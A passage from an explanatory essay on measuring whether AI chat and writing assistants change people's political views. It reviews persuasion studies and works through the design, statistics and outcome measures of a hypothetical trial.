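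A threshold of 0.15 is also fairly generous. In the earlier live chat, flattery affected people's belief that they were right. A label could remove almost a quarter of that effect and still count as making no meaningful difference. The inconclusive results are consistent with a label removing nearly a third of it.

### How far the gun-law result extends

Even a precise null result applies only to what the researchers compared. Everyone in the gun-law experiment argued about guns with an opponent, so the result concerns what the assistant added to an argument, not the effect of the argument itself. An assistant that encouraged people to have political arguments they would otherwise avoid could affect their views even if its rewordings had no effect.

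The result also depends on GPT-3's instructions, which a developer could replace in minutes without changing how the tool looked to users. When Argyle et al. later tested an AI told to persuade, even a single generic message changed attitudes about as much as tailored or interactive ones. The choice of model could matter too, as it did between two versions of GPT-4o in the *Levers* experiments. Results from GPT-3 are therefore weak evidence about newer models.

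Views on gun policy are unusually hard to change. The researchers chose the topic because it divides Americans and is almost always in the news, which also means most participants had already heard the main arguments. A reworded message might influence people more on an issue they have barely considered, such as a local planning rule.

The experiment also gave the assistant to both sides equally often. If a more polite message is slightly more persuasive, supporters and opponents of stricter laws would each have won over a few people from the other side, leaving overall public opinion unchanged. If only one campaign gave its volunteers the assistant, these effects would no longer cancel out, and opinion could shift towards that campaign's side.

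Nobody used the assistant more than once, so the experiment can't show what happens after months of use. Santoro and Broockman add a similar caveat to their own null results, saying that contact with more training and facilitation, as in the America in One Room experiment, might still change political attitudes.

The assistant did raise people's democratic reciprocity, their willingness to hear out an opponent. Argyle and colleagues see this as a benefit, and many people would agree, but it is still a change in attitude. In a more tentative analysis, they found that the assistant's benefits were largest in chats between people who disagreed most at the start. People who are more willing to listen could eventually change their policy views too, though nobody has tested this with the assistant.

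### A change of topic and a change of position

An assistant can also change the opinions people express without changing their private opinions. The campus newspaper The Daily Universe gives an example of the gun-law assistant in *BYU study explores how AI can make political discussions more civil* (2023). A supporter of stricter laws writes that "guns are a stain on democracy", and the assistant suggests "I understand that you value guns" instead. The example may not be from the experiment, but it shows how rewording a message can remove the writer's position while keeping the topic.

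For that check, Argyle and colleagues used software to group similar messages and GPT-4 to name the groups. Some names, such as "Enforcement of current laws is needed", suggest a position, so the check might have revealed a large-scale change of sides. But messages for and against stricter laws could both belong under "Stricter gun laws".

The check also compared total shares, not each original message with its rewording. If the assistant turned ten messages about self-defence into messages about school safety and did the reverse with ten others, the totals would not change. The same cancellation can hide changes in people's attitudes.

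Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested what readers think a writer believes in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. In their main experiment, 1,501 British adults each responded to three political proposals by rating their agreement from 0 to 100, listing their reasons and writing a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote its own paragraph from the rating, the reasons or the person's paragraph. The writers could edit the AI's version until it reflected their opinion.

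Writers made changes only 23 percent of the time, mostly minor ones. In 63 percent of cases, they preferred the AI's paragraph to their own, and about half of those who did said it reflected their opinion better. A separate group of 10,017 readers then rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI might be involved. The AI-assisted paragraphs made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, on scales from 0 to 100, than their own paragraphs did, and slightly less open to changing their minds.

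The writers' opinions hadn't changed, so a survey of their policy attitudes would have found no change. But their paragraphs gave readers the impression that they held stronger views. If this happened across a whole website, users might think the public was more divided than it was.

The gun-law assistant might have had a different effect, because its purpose was to make messages gentler. But a gentler tone can accompany a more extreme position. Röttger and colleagues found that AI-assisted writers seemed more extreme, but also 4.5 points friendlier and less angry. The closest match to the gun-law assistant is the group in which the AI reworded a full paragraph. In that group, impressions of the writer still changed by an average of 4.8 points when the AI was told to "rewrite" and 6.0 when told to "improve", compared with 10.5 when the AI had only a rating to work from. However, these averages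 cover 20 qualities, including clarity and friendliness, so they don't show how much more extreme a reworded paragraph seemed.

The writers disliked the idea of seeming more extreme, rating its acceptability at 35 out of 100 on average, compared with 81 for seeming clearer. Warning them made no detectable difference to how often they edited the AI's text or preferred it. The freedom to refuse a suggestion, which Argyle and colleagues emphasise, may therefore not protect people from a change they would object to if they noticed it.

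Röttger and colleagues also tried telling the AI to preserve the writer's position. Writers seemed 6.2 points more extreme with this instruction and 7.4 points without it. The researchers call the instruction "ineffective" because the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.08). But that p-value implies an interval from almost no change to a reduction of about 2.5 points, or a third of the distortion, so the instruction may well have helped. Using a model trained on readers' ratings to choose among several AI drafts cut the distortion by more than half, but fewer writers then preferred the AI's version.

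An assistant can also influence readers without changing the writer's views. In another experiment, with 7,996 readers, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.4 points closer to the writer's position than paragraphs written without AI did. The difference was 2.9 points where AI had most changed readers' impression of the writer, and undetectable where it had changed that impression least. Röttger and colleagues take this as a sign that the distortion is what persuades people.

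Another possible explanation is that a weak original paragraph makes the distortion look large and also makes it easy for the AI to write a more persuasive one. The AI changed impressions most when the writer's own paragraph was weak. Writers who seemed unconfident in their own words gained 18.3 points in apparent confidence, while those who already seemed confident gained 2.6. Under either explanation, researchers who measured only the writers' opinions would miss the effect on readers.

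## How to design the outcome measures

Researchers can do a lot before a trial begins to ensure that a finding of no change in policy views is informative. Much of the uncertainty about the gun-law result comes from how the researchers scored answers and how few people they studied. A new trial could use better scoring and more participants.

Suppose the invented city that wants to close its centre to cars hosts such a trial. Supporters and opponents of the closure argue by text in pairs. In half of the pairs, both people have a chat assistant that suggests more polite and attentive wording, and in the other half neither does. Each arm (randomly assigned group) has 250 pairs, or 500 people. The researchers want to know whether the assistant changes anyone's view of the closure.

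In the gun-law experiment, only one person in each assisted pair had the assistant, so the researchers could separate the effect of using it from the effect of receiving its messages. With 500 people per arm, that design would leave 250 recipients. If recipients moved by 3 points and users didn't move, the average across the arm would be 1.5 points. Giving the assistant to both people avoids this dilution, but the researchers then can't tell whether a change came from writing with the assistant or from reading its messages.

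### A baseline survey that seems unrelated

People who connect a survey with a conversation may repeat their old answers to seem consistent, or give the answers they think the researchers want. Running the survey and the conversation under separate names makes both errors less likely. Two weeks before the chats, a university opinion panel asks residents forty questions, four about the closure and the rest about buses, parks and rubbish collection. Later, a project with a different name invites some of them to chat with another resident. The researchers can explain the connection to everyone when the trial is over.

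*The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes* (Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon, 2017) used this arrangement to test door-to-door conversations about abortion. The surveys came from the University of California, Berkeley, and mostly covered other topics. The canvassers were volunteers from the Los Angeles LGBT Center. After 1,982 voters had completed the baseline survey, the volunteers visited them to talk about abortion or, for the control group, recycling.

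The abortion conversations had no detectable effect, and the confidence intervals ruled out increases in support above about 0.05 standard deviations. Broockman and colleagues find this reassuring, because if taking several surveys was enough to make people report changes that hadn't happened, an effect should have appeared. But this is only one experiment, and participants in another might be more eager to please.

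### What the baseline adds

The researchers also need the baseline for precision. If the standard deviation is 25 points and the correlation between the two surveys is 0.8, the variation left after adjusting for people's earlier answers has a standard deviation of

25 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 25 × √(1 − 0.64) = 15.

With 500 people per arm, using a baseline measure reduces the standard error of the treatment effect from 25 × √(2/500), or 1.58, to 15 × √(2/500), or 0.95. For researchers to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect, it must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero (1.96 for the significance test plus 0.84 for the 80 percent chance). The smallest effect they can reliably detect therefore falls from about 4.4 points to 2.7. Without a baseline, they would need nearly 1,400 people per arm to detect an effect that small.

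Real experiments have gained about this much precision. Santoro and Broockman calculate that in the first perfect-day experiment, adjusting for people's earlier answers and other characteristics made the estimates from 478 participants as precise as unadjusted estimates from 1,264. In the second, it made the estimates from 338 participants as precise as unadjusted estimates from 690.

Researchers should adjust for the baseline score in a regression rather than subtract it from the final score. If scores on both surveys have a standard deviation of 25, subtraction leaves a standard deviation of 25 × √(2 × (1 − r)), where r is the correlation between the surveys. When r is 0.8, this is 15.8, almost as low as with regression. When r is 0.5, it is 25, so subtraction gains nothing, and when r is below 0.5, subtraction makes the estimate less precise.

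A correlation of 0.8 is hard to reach with one question, because a person may misread it or click carelessly. In the abortion experiment, single items had an average correlation of 0.5 between surveys, while an index of several items reached 0.9. If each item has a correlation of 0.5, measures the same attitude equally well and has its own independent errors, an index of k items has a correlation of

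k × 0.5 ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × 0.5).

Four items give 2 ÷ 2.5, or 0.8, so the panel asks four questions about the closure. They could cover support for the closure itself, for fines on drivers who ignore it, for spending on the buses that would replace cars, and for a trial period.

The last adjustment is for pairs, because two people who had the same conversation tend to change by similar amounts. The conversation may soften both of them if it is friendly or harden both if it goes badly, so their answers contain less information than those of two people from different conversations. If the leftover variation has a correlation of 0.2 within pairs, the variance of the estimate is multiplied by 1 + 0.2, or 1.2, and the standard error rises from 0.95 to 1.04. Treating all 1,000 people as independent would make the confidence intervals too narrow. Santoro and Broockman allowed for the correlation by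 calculating their standard errors by pair.

| Correlation between surveys | Leftover standard deviation | Detectable effect, ignoring pairs | Detectable effect, allowing for pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No baseline | 25 | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| 0.5 (one item) | 21.7 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| 0.8 (four items) | 15 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 0.9 | 10.9 | 1.9 | 2.1 |

### Whether asking twice changes the answers

Many researchers have avoided asking the same question before and after a treatment, because asking it beforehand might draw people's attention to the subject or make them reluctant to contradict themselves later. In *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) compared asking twice with asking only afterwards in six studies. The two designs tended to give the same results, and asking twice gave much more precise estimates.

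In one of these studies, with 965 students, many whose answers had changed said their opinions hadn't. This is further evidence against relying on self-reported change, though it also suggests the students weren't deliberately repeating their earlier answers.

In a larger test, however, *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) found that asking the outcome question both before and after treatment made the measured effects slightly but consistently smaller across six experiments on 13,163 Americans. The paper still recommends asking twice in most cases, because the gain in precision usually outweighs the bias.

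In the city trial, measuring beliefs at baseline reduces the standard error from 1.73 to 1.04, allowing for pairs. An estimate's expected squared error is its squared standard error plus its squared bias, so asking twice would make the estimate less accurate overall only if it shrank the effect by more than √(1.73² − 1.04²), or about 1.4 points. For a true effect of 3 points, that is a reduction of nearly half, far more than a "small attenuation".

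Asking people about a belief twice might shrink the measured effect. This is more of a problem when researchers hope to show that an assistant is harmless, because a smaller effect makes harmlessness easier to claim. If they want to rule out an effect of 3 points and think asking twice might shrink effects by a tenth, they can test whether the measured effect is below 2.7 points.

Adding a baseline survey can also reduce the number of participants. *Balancing Precision and Retention in Experimental Design* points out that the expected gain in precision assumes the sample stays the same size. If the correlation between baseline and outcome is 0.8, the trial could lose up to 64 percent of its participants and still be as precise as one without a baseline. If the correlation is 0.5, the limit is 25 percent. But people who will answer two surveys may differ from people who will answer only one,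 and greater precision doesn't correct for that difference.

### A control conversation that differs only in the wording

Control pairs argue about the closure in the same app, for the same number of messages, and their conversations should take about as long as those in the treatment group. In the first perfect-day experiment, the typical conversation lasted 12.0 minutes for people who knew their partner was an opponent and 11.7 for the control group, so a difference in length can't explain the results. An assistant makes this harder because it interrupts people. Someone who has typed an angry message must wait while the software produces alternatives, and may cool down while waiting. In control chats, the app can hold messages for the same number of seconds and ask the writer to confirm them. Otherwise, the researchers might attribute an effect of the pause to the new wording.

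The software should choose each pair's arm only when the first suggestion is due. Until then, every chat works the same way, so the assistant can't affect who leaves before that point. Waiting also avoids filling the assisted arm with people who never saw a suggestion. Broockman and colleagues used similar reasoning in their doorstep study. Volunteers identified each voter before starting either type of conversation, and the researchers compared only the voters the volunteers had reached.

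Telling participants their condition too early can affect who takes part. In the first experiment by Santoro and Broockman, people who learned just before the call that their partner was a political opponent were slightly more likely to begin the conversation (p = 0.055), and men were somewhat overrepresented among them. Neither difference seems to have affected the results, but later assignment would have prevented both.

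### The order of the questions

After the chat, participants answer the four questions about the closure, then the questions on democratic reciprocity, and rate the conversation last. Someone who has just described her partner as thoughtful and respectful may feel she should concede something to him on the closure. So if the assistant improves the ratings, asking for them first could create a change in policy attitudes that the conversation itself did not cause.

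Earlier questions can have large effects on later answers, as Graham and Coppock found when they asked people how much they supported a politician before asking whether an accusation had changed that support. Santoro and Broockman first asked people about the conversation, including whether their partner supported the other party, and then asked how they felt about that party. Everyone answered in the same order, but the first questions may have reminded some people that their pleasant partner supported the other party.

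Attitude questions may also influence the quality ratings, so if a quality rating is the main outcome, it should come first. Questions asking people whether their beliefs changed should come last, because they reveal what the researchers are looking for.

### People who answer to please

Persuasion experiments are open to demand effects, where participants give the answers they think the researchers want, because only the treated group hears the case for a policy. Here, both arms have the same argument about the closure, so any hint about which policy view the researchers favor should be similar in each. But people who have seen the assistant's four reminders to acknowledge their partner's view can guess that the researchers value respect. The risk of demand effects is therefore greatest for democratic reciprocity and quality ratings, and smallest for policy attitudes.

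Santoro and Broockman argue that their results weren't due to participants trying to please the researchers. A wish to please should also have made people who talked about politics warmer towards the other party, but they didn't become significantly warmer. Santoro and Broockman acknowledge, though, that an unpleasant disagreement could have cancelled out this effect.

Researchers can test whether participants are answering to please them by telling a random half of each arm the expected result. If the assistant's effect is larger among those who were told, some of them are probably doing so. In this trial, the comparison could detect only differences of about 6 points or more, because it compares two treatment effects, each based on half the sample. A behavioural measure would partly guard against smaller distortions, because it requires more effort from participants than an agreeable answer.

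### Two ways of coding change

The researchers code each person's movement in two ways. Signed change shows whether the assistant helps one side, and change towards the partner shows whether it brings the two sides together or drives them apart. Without a control group, change towards the partner would be very misleading, because the researchers pair people who had clear opposing views in the baseline survey, and such people tend to score closer to the average when surveyed again. Suppose the supporters average 70 and the opponents 30, in a city whose average is 50. With a correlation of 0.8 between surveys, regression to the mean alone would bring them to 66 and 34, so each side would seem to have moved 4 points towards the other even without a conversation. The same shift occurs in both arms, so it cancels out when the researchers compare them.

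The choice of coding also changes the adjustment for pairs. If a good conversation moves both people towards each other, their changes are positively correlated when scored as movement towards the partner. When scored as signed change, one person goes up and the other goes down, so a correlation of 0.2 becomes −0.2, and the variance is multiplied by 0.8 instead of 1.2. The smallest detectable effect is 2.4 points for signed change, compared with 2.9 for change towards the partner. Researchers who calculate standard errors by pair get both adjustments right automatically.

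### One real action

At the end, the app offers everyone a second, unpaid conversation a week later with someone from the other side. The researchers measure willingness to listen by counting who turns up, since people may say yes just to be polite.

The trial is unlikely to detect small effects. If 20 percent of the control group turn up, turnout must rise by about 8 percentage points for the trial to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase. In the petition experiments, an AI that was trying to get signatures had larger effects than that, but an assistant that only rewords messages may not. If turnout doesn't change, that would therefore rule out a large effect but not a small one.

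The action researchers measure should depend on their question. If the city worries that the assistant might affect its public consultation on the closure, the researchers should count the responses people submit for and against the closure.

### Following up after some weeks

Five weeks later, the university panel sends its next survey, which includes the same four questions about the closure among many others and doesn't mention the chat. Researchers can use the answers to distinguish a lasting change from a brief reaction.

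Broockman and colleagues followed people up after one week and after five, and about 80 percent of those invited answered each time. At that rate, the trial would have 400 people per arm and could reliably detect effects of about 3.3 points. But effects usually fade. In the first *Levers* experiment, around 40 percent of the immediate effect remained after a month. With the same fading, an assistant that moved people by 3 points on the day would have an effect of 1.2 points at follow-up, and the trial would have less than a one in five chance of detecting it. For 3.3 points to remain after five weeks, the immediate effect would have to be about 8 points.

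The researchers should therefore report how much of the effect remains, with an uncertainty interval, rather than say it has gone. They could also average the immediate and later answers to reduce random error, as Broockman and colleagues did, but if the effect had faded, the average would understate the immediate effect.

Repeated follow-ups can make an effect seem more durable than it is, because people who remember their last answer may repeat it. To learn how opinions develop over several months, researchers can instead randomly assign each person to one of several follow-up dates.

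### Asking after every message

Surveying people only before and after a conversation can't show when they changed their minds. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had people talk with GPT-5 and rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 after each of its messages. People's answers followed two patterns. One group of 44 people ended up only about 4 points closer to the AI's position. The other group, of 40 people, shifted by about 44 points, mostly early in the conversation, and then drifted partly back.

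A designer could use such records to find the message that changed a person's belief. But answering the question may change the conversation. Someone who has just entered a rating of 70 may feel bound to defend it, or start watching for attempts to change it. Moore and colleagues warn that repeated questions can alter behaviour and may encourage people to keep their answers stable. The questions also make it obvious that the study is about changing beliefs.

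The control group had only nine people, who rated the same kind of statement but talked about an unrelated subject. That is too few to show how much ratings drift without an argument. The drift could be substantial because the AI always argued against a person's starting position, and regression to the mean would have moved ratings in the same direction as the AI's argument.

The city trial does not include a rating after every message. The assistant already interrupts the chat, and the ratings would make it even less like an ordinary argument. Including them in both arms would keep the comparison fair, but the trial would then measure the assistant's effect on people who were constantly monitoring their own opinions. Researchers who want to know when views change could run a separate trial in which only a random half of participants give ratings, then compare the two halves' final answers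 to see whether the ratings affected them.

### People who leave

Assigning people to groups late can't stop them from leaving after the assistant appears. Suppose 25 of the 500 people in the assistant group never answer the final survey, compared with 10 of the 500 in the control group. The people who remain in the two groups may then no longer be comparable.

The baseline survey lets the researchers check whether different kinds of people dropped out of each group, because it recorded what the missing people thought of the closure. Santoro and Broockman ran this kind of check and found no significant difference. Public records are a poor substitute for a baseline survey. Broockman and colleagues cite a study in which official and commercial data explained only half a percent of the variation in people's presidential vote choice, too little to reveal whether one side's voters had stopped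 answering.

Similar baselines don't prove that the missing people would have answered like everyone else. The safest approach is to work out the worst case. If the assisted people who answered average 61 and the control group 60, the apparent effect is 1 point. Each missing person's answer could be anywhere from 0 to 100, so the researchers first fill in the gaps in the way that makes the effect as small as possible, and then in the way that makes it as large as possible. The result ranges from about −2.9 to 4.2. The width of that range depends only on how many people are missing:

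100 × (5% + 2%) = 7 points.

So even a low dropout rate can undo most of what the baseline gained. *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes* (Coppock, Gerber and colleagues, 2017) proposes choosing a random sample of the missing people and trying much harder to reach them, for example with phone calls and a larger payment. The people reached stand in for the rest, and the worst-case calculation applies only to those who still can't be found. If researchers reach 80 percent of the sample, the range shrinks from 7 points to 1.4, though the small sample adds some random error.

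Researchers should send the final survey to everyone assigned to an arm, including people who left the chat early, because even an angry participant's answer is far more useful than a guess at what they would have said.

### Registering the plan

Before the first chat, the researchers publish a plan that names the main outcome and states how they will combine the items, score belief change, adjust for baseline beliefs and handle missing data. Otherwise, they could try several analyses and report the one they liked best. With ten independent outcomes and no real effects, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one will look significant at the 5 percent level.

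Researchers can still change a plan if they are open about it. Santoro and Broockman found ambiguities in theirs after cleaning the data and filed an amended version before looking at the results. They had also named two primary outcomes in advance.

The plan also needs to state the smallest effect of interest, because the equivalence test depends on it. If the city sets it at 3 points and the assistant has no effect, the trial has nearly an 80 percent chance of showing that change towards the partner is within that limit. Without the baseline, the chance would be about 7 percent. With a limit of 2 points, it would be 22 percent even with the baseline, and raising it to 80 percent would take around 1,150 people per arm. The researchers should settle this before recruiting anyone, because the sample size determines which claims of harmlessness they can make.

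Researchers should claim that the assistant had no meaningful influence on policy attitudes only if both codings pass, because an assistant that favours neither side still does harm if it pushes opponents further apart.

### Paid participants and ordinary users

Even a perfect trial would measure effects only on people who agreed to take part. Of the 7,756 people who completed the first survey for the perfect-day experiment, 478, or about one in sixteen, had a conversation. Broockman and colleagues, who invited registered voters by post to an online survey, planned for a 7 percent response rate. If the city trial had the same rates at both steps, the researchers would have to write to more than 200,000 residents to get 1,000 into a chat. A text chat should put off fewer people than a video call, but the number of invitations needed is a reason researchers often turn to companies that supply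 paid participants.

People who answer surveys also differ from those who don't. Voters whom Broockman and colleagues recruited by post were slightly better educated, more politically active and better informed than voters in general. Some theories of persuasion predict that such people are harder to influence. If they are right, a trial would underestimate the effect on the public. On the narrower question of whether to ask twice, Jordan and colleagues reached the same conclusion in each of three samples, two of them commercial and one recruited at random by a research organisation.

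Payment creates a different problem because paid participants put up with suggestions that ordinary users would switch off after a day. They also talk to a stranger about a subject someone else chose. The trial estimates the assistant's effect on people who keep using it, but the assistant's effect on the public also depends on how many people use it, how often and with whom.

To find out whether an assistant changes its users' beliefs, a company could switch it on for a random group of users and have a separate organisation survey them. This would need a very large sample if few people used the assistant. Broockman and colleagues give the example of a canvass that moves the people it reaches by 5 percentage points. If it reaches everyone assigned to it, researchers need about 3,200 survey responses to detect the effect. If it reaches only one in five, the average effect is 1 point, and they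 need 80,000.

### Choosing the main outcome

The main outcome should match the claim the researchers hope to make. The table shows which claims each outcome can support in a trial like this.

| Outcome | Use it to find out | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation-quality rating | whether people had a better conversation | treating a good rating as evidence about influence |
| Perceived understanding | whether the suggestions made partners feel heard | confusing being understood with being agreed with |
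| Self-reported change | whether people noticed an influence or object to it | errors in both directions |
| Policy attitude | whether the assistant changed opinions on the closure | missing opposite movements or small effects |
| Democratic reciprocity | whether goodwill extends to opponents in general | answers meant to please |
| Real action | whether people do anything differently | too few people to detect modest effects |

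A quality rating is the right main outcome when the assistant is meant to improve people's experience. A group that organises conversations between opponents might be choosing between two versions of an assistant, neither of which changes policy attitudes by more than the group's limit. The group would have good reason to pick the version that leaves people feeling better understood, and would learn little from another survey of policy attitudes.

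A trial large enough for policy attitudes may be too small for conversation ratings, because people can't rate a conversation before having it, which leaves no true baseline to adjust for. If ratings also had a standard deviation of 25, the smallest detectable difference would be 4.9 points, more than the 4-point gain that partners reported in the gun-law experiment. The researchers would then need about 750 people per arm to detect a 4-point gain.

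They should also show participants any AI label that the finished app will carry, since it may lower the ratings.
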